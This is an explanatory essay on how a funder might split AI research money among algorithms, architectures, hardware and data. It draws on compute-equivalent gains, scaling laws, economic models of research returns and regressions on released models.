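# Dividing AI research funding between algorithms, architectures and hardware

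## What is being divided, and how progress is measured

Most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the network. The network predicts the next word of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words produces the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their quality depends on how much computation goes into training, how well the training method uses it, and what text the network learns from.

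A funder who wants more capable AI can therefore pay for basic algorithm research, new network architectures or more efficient computing hardware. All three could deliver more capability per dollar, and they compete for the same budgets. A sensible division depends partly on who the funder is.

### Who pays, and for what

An AI company can hire researchers, buy data and rent computing power. Renting is normal even for the largest developers. Cloud providers own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A company can also test an idea at full scale and keep the result to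 itself. Companies that design their own AI chips, such as Google and Amazon, can pay for hardware research in-house.

A government agency, such as the US National Science Foundation, funds research mainly through grants and contracts, and it usually wants the results published. It can support university groups that study training methods, run a public computing cluster, or share the cost of a chip laboratory whose work no firm would finance alone.

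A foundation can offer fellowships, prizes, research grants and rented chip time for academics. This support pays for many small experiments but covers little of the work on the most capable models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs behind OpenAI's releases cost about $500 million in 2024.

### Algorithms, architectures, hardware, and data

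Basic research on algorithms aims to find better ways to train models. A typical subject is the optimizer, the rule that sets how far to move each parameter after each batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the older rule, uses one step-size setting for all parameters. Adam, introduced in 2014, keeps a running record of each parameter's recent adjustments and scales that parameter's step to match. In small-scale experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of optimizer changed the computation needed for a given result by less than a factor of two.

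Research on architectures changes the structure of the network. Before 2017, the standard design for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The Transformer, which Google researchers published that year, lets each position in a text draw directly on all the earlier ones. During training it processes every position at once, which suits chips that do many operations in parallel.

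Hardware research aims to produce chips that deliver more operations per dollar or per watt. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the average performance per dollar of chip spending was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's new Blackwell generation came to make up most purchases.

The three categories overlap. Architecture is a subset of algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues explicitly count the move from LSTM to Transformer as a change of algorithm. A funder therefore cannot add a published figure for "algorithms" to one for "architectures" to get a total, because both probably include the Transformer. Algorithms also overlap with hardware. FlashAttention is software, but it increases how much work a given chip gets through by computing the Transformer's central step with less traffic to and from the chip's memory.

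Data is a fourth candidate for funding. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han doubt that this result carries over to large models, which have the capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think model research contributed mainly by making very large training runs workable, which a comparison of small models would miss.

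The usual term, "algorithmic progress" or "software progress", covers more than algorithms. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes algorithms, data quality and training techniques, if they let a model reach the same capability with less computation. A reader who takes "algorithmic progress" literally will credit optimizers and architectures with gains that came from better data, such as filtered web pages.

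### Two meanings of "spending on compute"

Anyone with money can buy chips immediately at today's price, while funding research that improves chips lowers the price of computing power for every later buyer, after a delay. Historical accounts often group both under "compute" or "hardware". Epoch AI attributes the growth in the computation used to train frontier models to more chips running in parallel, longer training runs and better processors, and only the last of these comes from hardware research.

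Computing power also has two uses. Training compute is the number of operations that go into one released model. Research compute is used to work out how to build that model, including trial runs at various sizes, synthetic data, and models that are never released. Company accounts rarely separate the two clearly. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 finances listed $3 billion for training and a further sum for research, but outsiders don't know how the company distinguishes them, so Epoch AI combined them into about $5 billion of research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models used 9.6% of that total.

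The compute used to train released models can be a misleading guide to a company's total development compute, because the two can move in opposite directions. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop overall, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

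Research on algorithms also uses computing power, which matters for the budget. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes how researchers supply ideas and write code, then use compute to test them, so a shortage of either researchers or compute limits how useful the other can be. A grant for algorithm research that pays for salaries but not chip time may therefore achieve very little.

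### Operations and scaling laws

The FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the total FLOP for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters active at each step times the number of steps. Epoch AI gives a range of 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

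Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing the total by the number of operations one chip actually completes in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. For example, a chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, busy 30% of the time, completes about 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations therefore costs roughly $19 million. Better hardware lowers this cost by completing more operations for the same rent, which is an improvement in price-performance.

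What a developer gets for those operations is the subject of scaling laws. These are regularities, found by training many models of different sizes, that relate computation to loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and a are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.05, say, that proportion is about 11%. Progress by scale alone therefore gets expensive quickly.

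Loss is a narrow but useful measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text, and that it does not depend on the later stage in which developers train the model to solve problems and follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI published its own record of loss in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss in that record has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. But a plot of loss against release date does not separate the inputs, so the same curve could come from bigger runs, better architectures or better data.

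### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers separate the inputs by expressing them all in units of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes algorithmic progress in two ways, as less compute for a fixed capability or as more capability for a fixed amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain applies the first view to a single innovation.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They start with a model trained with compute C, add the innovation, and record the new score. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model without the innovation would need to reach that score. The gain is C′/C. If the improved model performs like an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

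The number is hard to interpret, partly because it depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method of tuning a model on human examples and preferences, above 3,900 for following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests.

It can also depend on scale. Suppose the removable loss is A · C^(−a) under an old method and B · C^(−b) under a new one. Asking how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one at C gives

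f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at any amount of compute. If b is larger, the gain keeps growing with compute, and the innovation is scale-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues found both cases. Adam's advantage over SGD looked constant across the sizes they tried, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. A foundation that tested new architectures only on small models could therefore reject one that would give large gains in a company's data centre.

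Even a company with full records has to choose the scale at which it measures efficiency gains, because the same research can give different figures at different scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the year's efficiency gain is about 3. If the company instead used the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, matching the resulting model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5.

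### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, as Epoch AI explains in its *Gradient Updates* newsletter. For example, if a developer spends 4 times as much on training as the year before, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, training compute grows by a factor of 4 × 1.4 = 5.6. If better algorithms and data also make each operation as useful as 3 were before, effective compute grows by a factor of 5.6 × 3 = 16.8, or about 17. These numbers are illustrative, though not absurd for one recent year at a leading company.

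The multiplication assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at the old and new scales, which is not true of innovations whose benefit depends on scale. It also assumes that the extra spending went into training. If the company had spent it all on experiments, training compute would not have grown fourfold, and any benefit would have appeared later, as part of the factor of 3 for efficiency.

### Past shares and the next dollar

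Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each input can be assigned a share of the total. In the example, spending accounts for 49% of the growth in effective compute, algorithms and data for 39%, and price-performance for 12%. Much of the evidence about AI progress comes in this form, and readers can easily mistake such shares for a recommended budget.

An input's share of past progress describes what it contributed over some period, regardless of what it cost. A funder instead needs to know the marginal return, the extra progress from one more dollar, which depends on how much others already spend and how many good ideas are left. For example, data had the larger effect in Patel and Han's experiments, but they note that the gains could stall if synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute for new human writing.

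Let the company in the example spend $10 billion on training compute and $500 million on algorithm research. It has another $100 million to place (these figures are illustrative too):

| Where the $100 million goes | Share of past growth | Effect on effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 49% | +1% |
| Algorithm research | 39% | +4% |

In this example, compute has the larger past share but the smaller marginal return. The extra money would add only 1% to the compute bill but a fifth to the research budget, and we assume that a fifth more research would raise the year's efficiency gain from 3 to 3.12. If it raised the gain only to 3.01, compute would be the better buy, even though the past shares would be the same.

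## Economic theory of dividing a research budget

If a dollar of algorithm research adds more progress than a dollar of training compute, a company should move money from compute to research. As it does, each further dollar of research will tend to add less progress, because the company funds its best ideas first, and each dollar taken from compute will lose more, because the company cancels its least useful training runs first. Once the last dollar spent on each adds the same progress, moving money in either direction reduces total progress. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal returns, and it applies to any number of uses of the budget.

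### From weights to budget shares

Turning the rule into budget shares takes a formula that links money to progress. A simple one is

P = w₁ ln R₁ + w₂ ln R₂ + w₃ ln R₃

where P is progress, Rᵢ is the money that destination i receives, and wᵢ is a weight for its importance. The weights add up to 1. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns: going from $10 million to $20 million adds as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

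One more dollar at destination i adds wᵢ/Rᵢ. The rule requires this to be the same number everywhere, say m, so Rᵢ = wᵢ/m. The three amounts must add up to the budget B, which makes m equal to 1/B, and therefore

Rᵢ = wᵢ B

Each destination gets a share of the budget equal to its weight. As an illustration, suppose the weights are 0.5 for algorithms (excluding architectures), 0.3 for hardware research and 0.2 for architectures. A budget of $100 million then splits into $50 million, $30 million and $20 million.

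A funder who chooses other shares sᵢ loses an amount of progress equal to the sum of wᵢ ln(wᵢ/sᵢ). This number is hard to interpret by itself, but one can convert it into money by finding the smaller, well-divided budget that would produce the same progress. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) similarly measures misallocated science funding by how much extra money the actual split would need to match a better one.

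| Algorithms / hardware / architectures | Well-divided budget with the same result |
|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 20% | $100 million |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | $93 million |
| 80% / 10% / 10% | $79 million |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | $28 million |

A funder with only a rough idea of the weights loses little by dividing the money equally, but giving almost nothing to two of the three areas wastes most of the budget. The logarithmic formula overstates the loss when an area gets no money, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no real field is that indispensable.

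Rᵢ has to include other funders' spending, which changes the best split for a small funder. Suppose others already spend $80 million on algorithms, $40 million on hardware and $10 million on architectures, and a foundation has $20 million to add. With the same weights, it should put $18 million into architectures, $2 million into hardware and nothing into algorithms, even though algorithms have the largest weight.

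Some evidence supports the logarithm. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that it is a good first approximation for fields made up of many unlike problems. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, output should grow linearly over time. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries, and US drug approvals look similar. But returns should be higher than the law predicts when a field is new and lower when it is nearly exhausted. Cotton-Barratt cites a study of first-rate contributors that fits a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones. Under a square root, four times the money doubles the output, so a young line of research can absorb more money before its returns drop to the level of an old one.

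The choice of curve can matter more than the choice of weights. *Theoretical research without projects* (2018) considers productivity of the form A·x^α, where x is a group's budget and α lies between 0 and 1. Equalizing marginal returns then gives each group money in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If one group is 10% more productive than another, it should get 21% more money when α is 0.5, but 2.6 times as much when α is 0.9. The paper mentions cross-country citation data that suggest an exponent close to 1, where small errors in judging productivity cause large changes in the budget. It also sets a minimum and a maximum for each group, which would limit these changes.

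### When one input needs the other

The sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, R₁^w₁ · R₂^w₂ · R₃^w₃. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas production function. Applied to research, its inputs are usually computing power and people, as in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025):

Y = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

Here Y is research output, K is research compute and L is researchers' labour. The exponent γ is an elasticity, so 1% more compute yields about γ% more output. Output is highest when a share γ of the budget goes to compute, regardless of chip prices.

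Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a more general version. If doubling all inputs doubles output, the share of its budget that a cost-minimising firm spends on each input equals that input's elasticity. We can therefore infer from a company's budget what it believes about marginal returns, though the belief may be wrong. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, instead estimated the elasticities from computer-vision models of 2012 to 2021 and calculated from them that a laboratory should spend 29% to 44% of its research budget on computing. In other US science and engineering, equipment generally accounts for less than 20% of the research budget.

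Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular degree of flexibility between people and chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a broader family, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much firms change their mix of inputs when relative prices change. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimising firm will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, the production function is Cobb-Douglas.

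If γ = 0.5 and each input starts at one unit, then Y = 1. Multiplying compute by ten while holding labour fixed raises output to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.82 when σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1), √10 = 3.16 when σ = 1, and (0.5√10 + 0.5)² = 4.33 when σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5). The last column of the table shows how the best budget changes if compute and labour start at the same price and compute then becomes ten times cheaper.

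| σ | Output, compute × 10 | Output, compute × 100 | Output, both × 10 | Compute's best budget share after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 10 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | 10 | 91% |

If the elasticity of substitution σ between compute and labour is 0.5 and labour is fixed at one unit, output can never exceed 2. Raising compute from ten units to a hundred increases output only from 1.82 to 1.98, because the researchers can't make use of the extra compute. At equal prices, ten units of compute and one of labour cost the same as 5.5 units of each, but the balanced purchase yields 5.5 instead of 1.82. The balanced purchase also yields more when σ is 2, but the gap is smaller (5.5 against 4.33).

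If an input becomes g times cheaper, spending on it relative to the other input changes by a factor of g^(σ−1). If the inputs are complements (σ < 1), a breakthrough that makes chips cheaper is therefore a reason to move part of the budget from chips to people. If they are substitutes (σ > 1), the cheaper input should take over most of the budget.

Whether compute and researchers are complements is still unsettled. Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution between them at AI companies is either 2.58, which makes them substitutes, or about zero, which makes them complements, depending on how the compute input is defined. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones explains the intuition for complementarity with the example that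 computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research nonprofit Forethought, calculates ceilings on the speed of progress in the reverse case, where labour grows without limit and compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, progress could become only about six times faster. Forethought doubts that such estimates apply, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and estimates over longer periods tend to be higher as firms reorganise around whatever is plentiful. It also notes that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers can run fewer experiments near the frontier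 than ten years ago, yet progress in algorithms has not obviously slowed. These are good reasons to distrust a precise ceiling, but they matter less for an annual budget, because a funder deciding next year's grants can't wait for laboratories to reorganise.

### Harder ideas and delayed results

The curves so far describe how returns diminish within one budget. Returns can also fall from year to year, as researchers use up the easier ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work with a standard equation for this, due to Jones:

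growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology (for example, the efficiency of training algorithms), I is research effort, and θ is a constant. If β is positive, progress gets harder as A rises. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort in a given year less than doubles that year's progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

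If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that A grows λ/β times as fast as I. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 0.4 for λ and 1.25 for the ratio λ/β in software. With those values, research effort would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year for algorithmic efficiency to keep tripling annually. Doubling the effort in a given year would raise that year's growth rate by 32%. If the funder then kept effort at twice its former path, efficiency would eventually return to its old growth rate, but at about 2.4 times the level it would have reached without the increase.

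As ideas get harder to find, a constant budget produces slower progress, and areas where this happens faster need more money to maintain their pace. Chips are the best-known case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip research can still be a good investment despite its high costs, because the value of each doubling has also grown with the number of chips sold.

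A funder who cares about when progress arrives should also discount each weight by how long the results will take. Suppose algorithms produce results after one year, architectures after two and hardware after five. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the earlier example's split of 50% for algorithms, 30% for hardware and 20% for architectures becomes 56%, 23% and 21%. A company in a race might discount at 30%, which would reduce hardware's share to 14%. A government with a longer horizon should therefore spend a larger share on hardware than a company with the same beliefs about the technology.

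However, fast growth in spending on computing can outweigh the discount applied to later savings, provided the better chip still suits the models in use when it arrives. If buyers spend $10 billion a year on computing today, a 10% cut in its cost saves them $1 billion a year. If they spend $100 billion a year by the time the chip arrives, the same cut saves $10 billion a year.

Cotton-Barratt points out that most research that goes unfunded today will happen later anyway, so a grant mainly produces results sooner. The gain is larger when others are unlikely to fund the same work soon.

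### Rare large successes

The average return on research hides large differences between projects. *Economic returns of research* models returns with a Pareto distribution, in which a few projects produce much of the total. With an illustrative exponent of 1.2, the best 1% of projects yield about 46% of all returns, and the median project yields less than a third of the average.

Software progress can also come in jumps. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Its efficiency rose gradually through many small improvements, then jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. A funder who measured the marginal return in 2019 would have badly underestimated it.

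If nobody can identify the big successes in advance, spreading money over many projects improves the odds of funding one. Ten random projects have a 10% chance of including one from the top 1%, while a hundred have a 63% chance. Consistent with this, *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) finds that organisations that test many ideas soon gain little from extra capacity to test a fixed set of ideas, while extra untested ideas stay valuable for longer, up to a point. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) draw a similar conclusion about grants in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*.

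A funder can also split a budget into grants that are too small. Grants that pay only for tiny models can miss designs whose advantages depend on scale, such as the Transformer. Chip research also has a minimum project size, because an unfinished prototype is of no use. One practical answer is to start many projects with small grants and give the most promising a much larger second grant.

### Spillovers and the case for public money

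A company applies the rule of equal marginal returns to its own profits, but society's return can be larger because competitors and customers also benefit. Google paid for the research behind the Transformer, and once the design was published, rivals could use it without paying. A chip maker keeps more of the benefit from its research, because it sells each chip and a buyer who studies one still has no factory to copy it with. This suggests that firms underfund publishable algorithm research more than chip development. The physics and materials science behind future chips are closer to the algorithm case, since other firms can learn from the published results.

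*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) traces the general argument to the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962), and cites a 2013 estimate that society's return on innovation is about twice the innovator's. With returns in that ratio, a firm turns down any project that costs more than the firm itself would gain, even if society would gain twice as much. A subsidy covering half the cost would correct this. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) finds that the right subsidy depends only on the ratio between society's and the firm's marginal returns, as long as the firm's research costs equal society's. The 2013 estimate covers innovation in general, so the ratio for AI algorithms could be well above or below two.

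The gap also comes from benefits to customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments on how much people would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The answers imply that the benefits to users are worth far more than the companies' revenues. The same reasoning applies whether companies publish an improvement or keep it secret.

Competition can also push research into the wrong areas even when innovators keep the full value of what they find. Hopenhayn and Squintani describe two researchers choosing between two problems. For example, one solution might be worth $150 million and the other $100 million. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 50% chance of solving it, and if both work on the same problem, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will solve it. Both choose the bigger prize, because each then expects about $56 million, compared with $50 million from working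 alone on the other problem. Their combined expected value is $112.5 million, but it would be $125 million if they split up. A public funder in this situation should support the neglected problem, since more money for the popular one would add to the crowding.

Together these arguments support public funding for basic research, especially when the work is publishable, slow to produce results and unpopular with companies. The main counterargument is that AI companies now keep more of the benefit of what they learn. In 2022, Besiroglu and colleagues treated the field's ideas as shared, arguing that even secretive companies were fairly open about AI research. Four years later, Cunningham and colleagues report that outsiders have little data on the training compute of models since 2024, and that companies have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns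 from the success or failure of its own attempts. Companies also tune their methods to particular chips and data centres, so rivals with different hardware gain less from copying them.

The reply is convincing for work close to a product. A company that can keep an improvement secret for a year and earn from it has good reason to pay for it, and a subsidy would partly replace money the company would have spent anyway. But secrecy is wasteful, because each company must rediscover what its rivals already know. It also gives firms little reason to fund research with no known use, because they can't tell whether the results will ever suit their products. Companies also don't keep everything secret. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the main innovations of its V3 model, which let others adopt them.

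### Whether better algorithms reduce spending on chips

Epoch AI argued in its newsletter that money for algorithms will increase spending on hardware, for two reasons. Better algorithms make a large training run more rewarding, since the same chips produce a stronger model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers use them in place of other things, including human labour. Many commentators had concluded from DeepSeek's V3 that better algorithms would save money on hardware, because V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B with about a tenth of the compute that comparable models used.

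Such an effect is usually called the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Epoch AI considers the label misleading. There is no general law, since better fuel economy in cars mostly reduces fuel use, while greater efficiency in using water has often increased consumption. The effect again depends on an elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and everything else people buy. If algorithms cut the price of AI services to a third, spending on them relative to other goods changes by a factor of 3^(σ−1), where σ is this elasticity. Relative spending falls by 42% if σ is 0.5 and triples if σ is 2.

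Better algorithms raise spending on training runs only under a further condition. Suppose a model's value to its developer rises with the logarithm of effective compute, g · C, where g is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. The value of a little more C is then proportional to 1/C and does not depend on g, so better algorithms would not change the best size of training run. For spending to rise, value must grow faster than the logarithm, for instance because a slightly better model wins most of the customers, or the innovation must be scale-dependent. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's changes to the V3 architecture to help even at unprecedented scales. It contrasts them with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and mainly lets more people reach an existing level of performance.

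The record of AI so far suggests that better algorithms increase spending on compute. The compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell by a factor of about three each year, while spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold. This is enough to reject the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that they caused the increase, because chips also became cheaper and investors more enthusiastic over the same years.

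The record for general computing is longer and less encouraging. The inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Computers' share of US GDP rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined to about 0.6%, according to Epoch AI's early 2025 essay. Epoch AI attributes this to saturation, since few people want a second phone. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones uses a broader measure of information technology and infers that σ is below 1, because falling prices have outweighed the spread of computers.

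Epoch AI expects AI to escape this pattern if it can replace workers across many occupations. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the share that computing hardware had in 2025, which leaves much room for spending to grow. If AI remains a tool that each person uses only a limited amount, demand will level off and efficiency gains will start to save money. Until then, cutting hardware research because algorithms are improving is probably a mistake, since better algorithms make each chip more useful and give developers a reason to buy more.

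## Statistical comparisons of released models

The most obvious evidence for setting the weights in a funding formula is the record of models that developers have already released. Researchers collect models with a known release date, training compute and test score, then estimate how much of the variation in scores compute can explain. They credit the rest to algorithms and data, as when a 2024 model outscores a 2022 model trained with the same amount of compute.

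Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of using released models to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given score falls. The first picks a score, lists the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measures the decline across those models. Few models qualify, so the results are noisy, and some estimates imply a 30,000-fold fall per year. The second fits an equation linking score, compute and date to every model at once. This uses more of the data but gives wrong answers if the equation is wrong. Both methods need each model's training compute, which the leading developers rarely publish.

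### Estimates of three to six times a year

Most later work starts from a study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation for how well each model predicted standard collections of text, and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three each year. Over the whole period the gain comes to about 22,000 times. (A steady tripling for eleven years would give 177,000, so the cumulative figure is closer to 2.5 times a year.)

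The equation assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. A co-author of the study, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, accepts that this is false and that it could matter a great deal. If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest training runs, part of their lead looks like an effect of compute, and the equation understates algorithmic progress. It overstates progress if weak laboratories use extra compute to make up for poor methods. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate, which would reduce a yearly tripling to a gain of 13% a year.

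*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reduces this problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that one developer trained with one recipe. It first puts 179 models on a common scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The second step relates capability to training compute F:

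C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, is 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The least reliable part of the estimate is k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimated gain of 4 times a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. In the same data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With compute held fixed, algorithms and data would have added about 0.3 units a year, slightly more than half. But the range for that contribution is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so their share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths.

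### A regression on 809 models

A larger comparison found a much bigger role for compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

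The left side is the log-odds of the score y, which is 0 when y is 50% and 2.2 when y is 90%. The training compute c is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Each release period has its own δ, which measures progress shared by the whole field. Each large developer has its own ν, for methods that only it uses, and smaller developers in the same size group share one. The error term ε is whatever the equation cannot explain about an individual model.

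Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period, which began in July 2024, score 0.69 higher than models from the first period with the same compute. Shared progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by about 7.5, or 10^(0.69/0.79).

Compute efficiency varies even more between developers than between periods. Microsoft's models use compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models.

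Mertens and colleagues get a different result when they look only at the best model in each period. Llama 2 70B was the best in the first period and scored 30.2%, while GPT-4.5 was the best in the last and scored 84.6%. They also compare the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%, which were Google's Flan-UL2 at the start and Nvidia's Minitron 4B at the end.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
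|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which alone would account for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance. Below the frontier, the compute needed to pass the 15% mark fell 50-fold, with shared and private methods contributing about equally. Including small developers raises the reduction to almost 8,000-fold.

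The estimate of shared progress is fragile, however. The published coefficients for the second and third periods are almost identical (0.70 and 0.69). Taken literally, this means the field's common methods improved nearly eightfold and then stopped improving in mid-2024, which is implausible. The estimate also depends on which models are in the sample. Among 122 models from major developers, the coefficients imply that shared progress was worth a factor of about 2. Among the larger half of those models, the factor is about 50, and ten times the compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79.

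### Anthropic's account of its own models

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in December 2026. As 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports, he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and had been so fast that total training compute now predicted a model's abilities much less well than its pretraining loss did. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limits on its research. But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

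McCandlish disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations. The same day, McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家, and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If it does, compute may account for more of the gains at other companies.

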